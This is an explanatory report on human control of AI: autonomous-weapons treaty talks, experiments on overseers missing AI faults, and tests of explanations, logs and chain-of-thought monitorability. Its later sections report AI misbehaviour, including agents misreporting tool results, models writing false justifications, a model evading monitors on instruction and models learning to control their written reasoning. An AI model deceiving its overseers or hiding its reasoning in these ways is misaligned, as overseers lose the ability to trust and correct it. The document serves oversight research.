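The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. A person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. At an expert group's session in March 2026, several states wanted binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", while others disagreed sharply, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

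On 4 September the group adopted by consensus a report that contains elements for a possible instrument but isn't itself a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements the following week in a session recorded in the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirm that the laws of war apply to it, and require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with those laws. They also include measures to reduce risk and assign responsibility.

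Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under this text depends on what it can do, not on its intended use. In another United Nations transcript, the chair explained that if the people planning an attack have identified a particular formation, the weapon is attacking a group of targets that humans chose. If they specify only a class of targets and the weapon decides which objects belong to it, the weapon counts as autonomous. An order to "attack tanks" therefore leaves the machine a decision that a commander could have made by picking out one column of tanks.

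The group also changed "human judgement and control", the wording in earlier drafts, to "control and human judgement". Human Rights Watch (2026) had recommended attaching "human" to both nouns, because a requirement for "control" alone might allow software to do the controlling. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

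The drafts show more clearly what such control would involve. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* proposed a responsible chain of command and limits on the weapon's targets, duration, area and number of engagements. The draft that states were discussing in early September included assurances that only a human could change the weapon's targets and mission parameters, and a means of deactivating it. Hours before adoption, Türkiye stated its understanding that one of these measures would still allow a weapon to navigate and protect itself within parameters that a human had authorised.

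Some of these measures are easier to check than others. A tester can let the permitted time run out and see whether the weapon stops, or try to make it change its own mission. Judging whether the area was a sensible choice requires knowing what the commander knew about the people in it.

### From "explainable" to "can be understood"

The July draft of the report required that a weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and called for tests in realistic and variable environments. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, considered these provisions essential in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

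The adopted report omits all four terms, as well as references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch says that states including Russia and the United States weakened the text. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair had acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed concepts in the laws of war.

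The requirement that remains in the chair's summary is that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". The chair had explained during the talks that states can ensure that understanding is possible, but that it is difficult to ensure that someone understands. The word "enabled" in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act allows the same weakening, from requiring that people do something to requiring only that they can. The summary doesn't mention who must be able to understand the weapon, how well or by when.

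The missing terms would have served different purposes. A commander might understand that a drone will strike any active radar in a ten-square-kilometre area during the next half hour, and can therefore anticipate its effects. An operator who sees the drone turning towards a hospital needs some indication of what it has identified to decide whether to stop it. If it then hits the hospital's weather radar, investigators need traceability to reconstruct what happened. General knowledge of the weapon's effects would not be enough for either task.

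Even so, states could test the weaker requirement. They could give commanders a weapon's documentation and a set of situations, ask them to predict what it would strike, and then run those situations on a range or in a simulator. If commanders predicted strikes on radars but not one on the hospital, the test would show that they did not understand the weapon well enough. The chair's account does not require states to do this.

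### A restatement of the law, or the start of a treaty?

Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgement" creates no legal standard beyond the existing laws of war. It also stated that the phrase does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia agrees that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. It sees no convincing case for new prohibitions and argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

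Some critics agree with Türkiye about what the final report does. A Lieber Institute post concludes that it does little more than repeat existing law. If so, a state could accept every paragraph and change nothing about its weapons. Supporters reply that the report gives negotiators common ground. Austria was disappointed that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions, but still wanted to use the elements as the basis for a treaty.

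The ICRC wants new rules that would ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger or whose target profile represents people. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily. The bus may be a lawful target while soldiers are using it, but a weapon that still treats it as a target after it returns to civilian use could kill ordinary passengers.

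These proposals have a practical advantage because they reduce the number of judgements people have to make during an attack. An inspector could present human figures to the weapon's sensors and check that it never selects them. It would be much harder to test whether an operator can tell, in the seconds before a strike, that a wounded soldier is trying to surrender. People would still need to use judgement in some cases, such as when a tank is parked beside a school.

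At the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

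An expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force. One option is a binding protocol, and Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to one is "still open". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations. States could conclude a treaty outside the convention, as they did on landmines in 1997, but it would not bind countries that refused to join.

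### Attempts at checkable criteria

Scholars have tried to make the general phrases more specific. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) argue that the amount of human control required should vary with the weapon and its use. In every case, they argue, human control should prevent unlawful attacks when the weapon fails, keep someone legally accountable, and leave decisions about people's lives to moral agents. Under the strictest control, a person chooses the target. Under looser control, the machine chooses and a person either approves the attack or has a limited time to veto it.

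Their default is the strictest control, because nobody can be certain how an autonomous weapon will behave. States could allow less control only for uses they had listed in an international agreement. Shooting down incoming missiles would be an obvious candidate, since a person may not have time to approve each interception. With such a list, an inspector could check whether a weapon used against vehicles in a town really requires a person's approval. But such approval can be nominal, so the inspector would still have to measure how well that person decides.

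In *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*, Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021) translate values such as accountability into concrete requirements for a particular operation, then check these before and after the flight. For a surveillance drone, a requirement might be that an authorised person approved the flight area and that the drone stayed inside it. Because the checks use only observable facts, an inspector doesn't need to see the drone's internal workings or assume anything about the operator's technical skill.

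This makes the method practical for opaque or complicated systems. However, checks before and after a flight can't prevent harm during it unless they lead to limits the drone obeys or warnings someone can act on. As with any limits set in advance, whoever wrote the list may also have overlooked something that mattered.

### What each field can measure

Much of the difference between vehicle and weapons rules comes down to what a tester can make fail:

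| Requirement | A test that it could fail | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop | Ignore transition demands and time them | Whether drivers understand the traffic by then |
| The driver holds the wheel and appears attentive before the system switches off | Take the wheel while looking at a phone | Whether the driver has noticed the hazard |
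| The weapon attacks only within a set area and period | Let the time run out, or place a target just outside the boundary | Whether the area and period were good choices |
| Only a human can change the weapon's targets | Offer the weapon a more attractive target that nobody authorised | Whether a human's change is justified |
| The weapon never targets people (the ICRC's proposal) | Present human figures to its sensors | Whether there are people in or near its other targets |
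| Commanders exercise appropriate judgement | Compare their decisions with agreed answers, where any exist | Cases in which experts disagree |

A time limit is easy to test because it has a clear start and finish, and the tester doesn't need to know the right decision. Because the ten-second limit is the same for everyone, an approval authority in one country can repeat a test done in another. Regulation 157 requires the car to record transition demands and takeovers, so investigators can also check the timing after a crash. Weapons tests, by contrast, are often secret, and an enemy has reason to create situations that the testers didn't consider.

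Questions of judgement, like questions of fairness in the benefits office, often have no agreed right answer. The laws of war forbid attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Two conscientious commanders may weigh the same facts differently, and no one can tell from the outcome or the time they took which of them was right.

States could still test part of it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four workshops for the September session that use realistic combat scenarios and legal questions. Several experienced commanders and military lawyers could answer such scenarios independently. The scenarios on which nearly all of them agreed could then be used as seeded faults to test operators, at the pace and with the screens they would have in the field. Scenarios that divided the experts would not count toward a pass mark, but they would show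 which decisions the military shouldn't leave to an operator with a few seconds to veto an attack.

A weapons rule could also follow the vehicle rules and set a minimum time for each approval. This would rule out two-second decisions and be easy to enforce from the logs, but an operator could still wait thirty seconds without looking at the target and then approve it. A car's automatic stop protects a driver who does nothing, whereas the equivalent for a weapon, a gate that blocks an attack until the operator approves it, gives no protection if the operator approves everything.

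## Experiments on whether overseers catch faults

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a coding agent's work and asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to check it. Participants fixed only 39% of the planted faults that gave no outward sign, and they were usually confident in the faulty work they handed over.

Each participant worked through six short tasks, such as adding up members' charges and refunds. The agent edited the code directly. Participants could then read it, run it on their own examples, question the agent or make changes. The program had to pass an automatic check before they handed it over, but they were warned in the instructions that the check covered only basic functionality.

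The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two it had an obvious fault, which made the check fail and was exposed by a comment. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, so it was wrong but passed the check. In the billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The rate ranged from 1 in 12 for a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes to 9 in 12 for the billing program. The overall rate therefore depends on how difficult these defects were.

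Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than people with less. Organisations should probably choose overseers more for their knowledge of the work than for their experience with AI agents.

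### Feeling careful, looking busy and catching the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three things that people often call oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is the checking an observer can see, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is finding and fixing the planted defect, the only one of the three that a hit rate measures.

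Participants' confidence barely predicted whether they caught a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers showed them their results after three tasks, but their average confidence on the silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat better. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than people who gave themselves low ones, so a manager couldn't use the ratings to compare caseworkers. Caseworkers who knew the ratings counted would also have a reason to inflate them.

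Activity can be just as misleading. In nine out of ten silent-defect tasks, participants did some checking beyond the automatic check, but they often checked the wrong thing:

| What participants did | First three tasks (36 silent defects) | Last three tasks (35 silent defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic check | 92% | 91% |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 50% | 63% |
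| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 28% | 51% |

Many participants reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code. In the billing task, even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would have missed the fault. Someone had to enter a charge and an equal refund to see that the balance wasn't zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the fault but misread it.

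This real case parallels the chain from cue to cancellation in the benefits office. The biggest loss came when people had to work out what might be wrong. A log that recorded only whether someone ran an extra check would have listed 65 of the 71 tasks as checked.

Careful people can also look idle in logs. When participants caught a silent defect, they spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% when they missed it, possibly because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish the two cases, but time on the task did, averaging 10.8 minutes for caught defects and 5.8 for missed ones. Part of that difference may be the time it takes to repair a fault after finding it.

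### How much of the problem is the machine?

All the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* checked an AI agent's code, so we can't tell whether they would have caught more faults in a colleague's. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made this comparison in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise with an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the mark and told the others that an AI system had.

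The correct mark was easy to work out because the page labelled each of the pupil's five answers as correct or incorrect. The pupil deserved 8 in the harsh version, with four correct answers, and 2 in the lenient version, with one. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far these were from the correct mark.

When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up about 1.4 points from the correct mark if they thought the harsh mark came from a colleague, and about 1.6 points away if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased this error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

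The labels were randomly assigned, so the experiment is good evidence that the AI label itself caused teachers to leave more of a harsh error in place. But the effect is small compared with the error that remained under either label. A teacher who changed nothing would have been 3 points off, and even those who thought they were correcting a colleague left nearly half of that error on average. Most of the remaining error seems to come from showing people a proposed answer, whoever they think it came from.

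The AI label had a clear effect among teachers who were confident with technology and no significant effect among less confident teachers. The estimates for some of the groups overlap, so this is weak evidence that people who are confident with technology make worse overseers, though it is a reason not to assume they make better ones.

### From trusting bad machines to overruling good ones

Psychologists studied these problems long before AI agents existed. In Norman Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Later work on vigilance, which *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises, also found that detection falls as the watch gets longer and the signal rarer. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony that automation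 leaves people to handle failures while taking away the routine practice they need to do so.

Research on automation bias grew quickly in the 1990s. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes two early results. Experienced pilots in a simulator made dangerous decisions after faulty advice, and radiologists missed cancers when their software was wrong. However, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review focused on healthcare, reports that most studies found better performance overall when people used decision-support software. The same software can help in most cases and cause new mistakes in others.

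A more recent experiment on factory-style inspection suggests that people miss an AI's omissions more often than its false reports. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), participants inspected images with an AI's help. They got 47% of cases wrong when the AI overlooked a fault, but only 8% when it reported a fault that wasn't there. A false report gives people a particular place to check, whereas an overlooked fault could be anywhere in the image. An auditor who tests overseers only with planted false reports would therefore overestimate how often they catch the AI's mistakes.

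As machines have improved, researchers have paid more attention to people who overrule correct machine decisions. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Wilson and colleagues use in their case against "humanwashing", Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, by a modest 0.23 standard deviations. Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about highly reliable systems in 2025. In an example from In-Mind, radiologists diagnosed a lung cancer from CT scans with about 60% accuracy and an AI with 80%, but radiologists working with AI did worse than the AI alone.

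This can happen even when the people are useful, as in the benefits office. Each day its caseworkers let through nine wrong suspensions and block 28 sound ones, for a total of about 37 wrong outcomes, compared with 30 if the agent worked alone. In a study of overall accuracy, the caseworkers would appear to make things worse, even though they stop about 21 people a day from wrongly losing money.

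People can trust a machine too much and too little in the same job. In an online experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, fact-checkers put in less effort when the AI was confident, but also gave its predictions too little weight. A major reason they underweighted the predictions was that they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. Telling such people to trust the AI less might get them to check more, but it would also make them ignore more good advice.

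Human involvement does not always make results worse. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) had teams assess whether social-science research could be reproduced. Teams that used AI as an assistant did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams working without AI.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tested this with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did.

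In a test where half the cases are faulty, these people would therefore catch 93% of the faults. In a job where one case in a hundred is faulty, they would catch 70%. Over 10,000 cases with 100 faults, a manager relying on the test would expect them to miss 7 faults, but they would miss 30.

Faults are even rarer in many real jobs. Breast cancer screening in North America finds three or four cancers for every thousand women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence that radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible to it, and that drivers notice fewer hazards when hazards are rare.

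Researchers have several explanations for why people miss rare targets. One is that people raise their threshold for reporting something they rarely see. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) uses this explanation to analyse earlier experiments. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes another possibility, that people get into the habit of answering "nothing there" and sometimes do so too quickly. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributes most of the misses to drifting attention.

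The explanations call for different remedies. Letting people take back a hasty answer might help with the habit, but it would not help someone who looked carefully and decided that the evidence was too weak.

These experiments mostly used images, so the loss could be smaller or larger for caseworkers reading files. The safest course is to test caseworkers at the fault rate they face on the job. In the benefits office, 5% of suspensions are wrong. If the office mixed its 59 seeded faults with 400 sound suspensions and tested everyone in a single session, 13% of the cases would be faulty. Adding six seeded faults a day to the normal 600 cases would take ten working days but raise the fault rate only to about 6%, the highest its operating conditions allow.

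This approach becomes slow when faults are very rare. If one suspension in a thousand were wrong, the office would get about three real faults a week. Even if it doubled the fault rate by seeding about three more each week, it would need nearly five months to seed 59. For such faults, an organisation has to choose between a quick test that probably overstates its staff's performance and a long one that may finish after the supplier has changed the system.

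### What a laboratory result can promise

If caseworkers catch only 70% of faults when they are fresh, have plenty of time and know that faults are common, they are unlikely to catch 95% in everyday work. An experiment under favorable conditions can therefore refute a claim about everyday work much more easily than it can support one.

That reasoning depends on the conditions being generous in every respect, and they rarely are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, four of the six tasks contained a fault, which should have made people more watchful. One participant suspected a trap after learning that they had failed a task. But another said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more if it mattered. Most participants weren't expert programmers, and none had months of experience with that agent. The 39% could therefore be too high or too low for professionals at work.

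The Greek study did use professionals, but each of them marked a single exercise with the answers already labelled, and no real pupil's grade depended on it. The study therefore can't show how teachers behave after an AI has been right hundreds of times in a row. Labelling the answers also removed most of the difficulty of marking, so the study tests whether teachers will correct an obvious error, not whether they would find a subtle one.

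Studying people during real work solves some of these problems and creates others. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents at an X-ray facility. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors introduced by the agents that the paper calls "cogs". Another agent often caught an error first, so these percentages don't measure how often the person caught errors they had a chance to find. Because the errors occurred naturally, there is also no list of planted faults to show how many everyone missed.

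### Remedies and their costs

**Judging before seeing the machine's answer.** People who might be swayed by a proposed answer could form their own view before seeing it. Researchers call designs that make people stop and think like this "cognitive forcing", and Dissanayake and colleagues cite studies from 2021 and 2025 that found they can reduce over-reliance on AI. The main drawback is the extra time. If forming an independent view added three minutes to each 12-minute check, the benefits office would need 25 caseworkers instead of 20. The method also suits some jobs better than others. A caseworker can decide a claim before looking at the agent's proposal, but a programmer who wrote the whole program first would no longer need the agent.

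**Warnings and training about known errors.** *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI's help, told 33 participants that the system made errors. They clicked an average of 22 times in one detailed view of the data, compared with 12 for the 28 people in the control group, but spent only about two minutes on the level above it, compared with almost four. Individuals varied enormously. The warning seems to have changed where people looked, but clicks and minutes measure behavioural oversight, not whether anyone made better choices.

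Feedback on people's own mistakes looks more promising. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 28% of silent defects before they saw their results and 51% afterwards. Their checks were better aimed and they understood more of what they found, though they did not check more often. Everyone received feedback, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* warns that people make errors with computer support for many reasons, so training aimed at "over-reliance" may not address all the causes.

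**A second reviewer.** *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues had two people search together, detection of rare targets did not increase. Two people may do better searching separately, because they are less likely to influence each other. Breast-screening programmes often use two readers for this reason. Doing the same at the benefits office would take 40 caseworkers.

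Wolfe and colleagues also forced people to respond more slowly, without success. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent almost twice as long on the defects they caught, but this may be because thinking hard takes longer. It doesn't show that reviewers would catch more if they were required to take more time, since forcing people to slow down doesn't make them think hard.

The vigilance experiments suggest that people should take turns, working shorter shifts. But the signals in those experiments disappeared within moments, while a screening image or a benefits file stays in front of the reviewer until they move on. A lapse of attention that would make someone miss a signal in the experiments may only delay a reviewer by a few seconds, so the benefit of shorter shifts may not carry over. Halving each caseworker's daily checking from six hours to three wouldn't increase the total hours of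 work, but the office would have to train and test 40 people.

In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but a target's rarity still affected performance more than its reward did. An office that paid caseworkers a bonus for each wrong suspension they caught would also give them a reason to flag correct ones, so it would have to monitor the false-alarm rate.

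**Seeded faults with feedback.** Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, and only one increased the detection of rare targets. They interrupted normal work with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. People then caught more rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as you would expect if the bursts had lowered their threshold for reporting a target. In the benefits office, every extra percentage point of false alarms would block about six more sound suspensions a day.

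*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two readers. The method may still be worthwhile, because a few extra cases may cost much less than a second reader. But an office with two independent reviewers shouldn't expect to do better by replacing one of them with seeded faults.

The effect of a caught fault may also wear off quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from six people, so the true difference could be much smaller. If the difference is real, one seeded fault a day would do little to help a caseworker catch faults in the other 29 cases they check.

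If the office tells caseworkers immediately about each seeded fault they miss, it trains them while testing them, and their hit rate may fall again once the seeding stops. The office can either withhold the results until the test is over or keep seeding faults permanently and make the feedback one of the guarantee's operating conditions.

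## Tests of whether the system can be understood

Training and feedback only help caseworkers make better use of what is on the screen. If the screen leaves out the employer's name, even the best caseworker can't tell that the wages belong to somebody else. A human control guarantee therefore also needs evidence about what the system shows its overseers. An overseer can learn about a system from explanations of single outputs, confidence estimates, logs of its actions and, with language models, the reasoning the model writes out as it works.

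### Faithful explanations and useful ones

An explanation of a single output points to the factors behind it, such as the payslip that led the benefits agent to propose a suspension. The explanation is faithful if those factors really produced the output, and useful if it helps the overseer decide correctly whether to let the output stand.

A printout of every calculation inside the agent would be perfectly faithful, but no caseworker could use it. Conversely, the agent might cite the address on a payslip even though the address played no part in its decision. That explanation is unfaithful, but a caseworker who sees that the address is in the wrong city will still stop the suspension.

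To test whether the explanation is faithful, an inspector can remove the payslip and run the agent again. If the agent still proposes the suspension, something else was enough to produce that proposal. To test whether the explanation is useful, the office gives similar caseworkers the same seeded faults, with and without the explanation, and compares their hit rates and false-alarm rates.

Both rates matter because an explanation may make people more willing to accept outputs without making them better at telling good ones from bad. Suppose the agent starts adding explanations, and the caseworkers' hit rate falls from 71% to 60% and their false-alarm rate from 5% to 2.5%. Their sensitivity, $d'$, is still about 2.2. They now block 14 sound suspensions a day instead of 28, but let through 12 wrong ones instead of 9. Wrong outcomes fall from 37 to 26 a day, but three more people a day wrongly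 lose their money.

The factory-style inspection experiment from the last section, in which people missed many of the faults that an AI had overlooked, also tested explanations. In part of the experiment, participants saw highlights on the area of the image that the AI had based its verdict on. The highlights made participants faster and helped when they marked the real fault. But when the highlights marked an intact area and the fault was elsewhere, participants made more mistakes and looked at the real fault less often. An auditor should therefore test explanations separately on cases where the AI is wrong.

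Mitchell and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust, because people rarely examine each detail and may anchor on the explanation. People also take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Asking overseers which design they like is not a sufficient test, since early evidence suggests that people may dislike systems that reduce their over-reliance.

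Overseers want insight into how the AI decides. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with other approaches, such as using what they knew of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded. This suggests explaining how the system tends to fail as well as why it produced each output. But the workshops collected people's experiences and wishes, and didn't establish which screen design helps overseers catch more errors.

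### Confidence estimates

A confidence estimate is the probability that the system assigns to an output being correct. Engineers check its calibration by grouping outputs with similar estimates and comparing those estimates with the share of outputs that were correct. For example, about nine in ten of the suspensions to which the agent assigns 90% confidence should be correct.

Good calibration alone doesn't make an estimate useful. Since 570 of the 600 daily suspensions are sound, an agent that assigned 95% to every one would be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates wouldn't help caseworkers find the 30 wrong ones. Suppose instead that the agent assigns 99% to 400 suspensions and 87% to the other 200, and that both figures are accurate. The 200 then include 26 of the 30 wrong suspensions. Seven caseworkers could check those 200, compared with the 20 needed for all 600, and at their usual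 hit rate they would stop about 18 of the 26. The four wrong suspensions in the 99% group would take effect unchecked.

The most dangerous errors are those the agent makes with high confidence. A stranger with the claimant's name and date of birth is an almost perfect match, so the agent may assign its highest confidence to the fault that caseworkers are there to catch. People may also make less effort when they see a high confidence figure, as the fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did. An inspector should therefore seed some faults among the high-confidence outputs and recheck the calibration whenever the wage data change.

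### Action logs

An action log lists what an agent did, including the commands it ran, the files it changed and the results it received. An inspector can measure its accuracy by running a known sequence of actions and counting how many appear correctly in the log. The software that carries out the commands should write the log, because agents can misreport what their tools returned. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking an agent to summarise a file that someone has deliberately deleted. A reliable log will show that the agent couldn't open the file, so the inspector knows that the agent made up any summary it gives.

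Logs are best at revealing obvious harm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's model, highly destructive actions are usually enough on their own to convince a reviewer that the agent misbehaved. Subtler misbehaviour can look like ordinary work or an honest mistake. If an agent does badly at a task, its log can't show whether it could have done better.

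A caseworker can stop a wrong suspension without knowing whether the system made an isolated mistake or misbehaved deliberately. Her supervisor might need to know, because an isolated mistake calls for correcting one case, while a system that misbehaves deliberately may need to be switched off.

### What monitorability measures

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If the benefits agent wrote that it had matched a claimant by surname alone, a caseworker would learn something that may not appear in any log.

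A model's written explanation isn't always a faithful account of how it reached its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers the hints pointed to, the models often wrote false justifications.

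However, checking whether an explanation mentions a hint may be a harsh test of faithfulness. In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

An overseer may not need a faithful account anyway. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that written reasoning can provide useful evidence even if it doesn't explain how the model reached its answer. Monitorability is a measure of that usefulness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines it as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. In the usual tests, the monitor is a second AI model that reads a record of the first model's work and answers a question about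 it:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the task has few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that only certain theorems can solve, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome test, the monitor has to detect something that researchers can verify independently, such as whether a coding agent cheated on an impossible task.

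*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the usual score as a simple product. With $H$ for the monitor's hit rate and $F$ for its false-alarm rate, it is

$$\text{monitorability} = H \times (1 - F)$$

A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of good ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero. But a monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 50% of good ones scores 0.45, the same as one that catches 50% and wrongly flags 10%, although the second misses five times as many bad cases.

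A high score also doesn't show that a person could have understood the text, because the monitor is a machine. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this. It measures legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models did well on both, but an AI model did the rating here too, and the paper presents the method as a complement to tests with deliberately evasive models. The benefits office would still have to find out whether its own caseworkers catch more faults when they can read the reasoning.

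### The fall in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model's monitorability had decreased relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card compares the two models according to what the monitor could see besides the task itself:

| What the monitor sees | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
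| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | Lower at most lengths |

Astra tends to write less, and sometimes writes nothing, so the monitor has less evidence. That accounts for most of the fall, but in two of the tests Astra scored lower even when its reasoning was long. The researchers' intervention had shifted its answers, while its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. When OpenAI examined individual records, it found that several of Astra's apparent gains came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. In adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes avoid detection when OpenAI instructed it to.

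OpenAI released Astra anyway because the model respected safety and security restrictions more often than Sol did. The company regards a model's good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an addition. That reasoning may justify a release, but it can't support a guarantee that somebody will notice dangerous behaviour.

### Why each version needs a new test

A guarantee that depends on readable reasoning has to be retested for each new model version, because earlier results may not hold. In March 2026, OpenAI began reporting how well its models could change their written reasoning when told to, for instance by avoiding a particular word. A low score is reassuring because it suggests that a model can't easily disguise its reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was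 10,000 characters long. An accompanying study found that a common form of training made models worse at controlling their reasoning.

Six months later, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time when its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Sol succeeded 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. These three figures can be compared with each other, but not directly with the March figure, because long reasoning is harder to control. OpenAI also found that Astra's ability increased during training, unlike that of earlier models.

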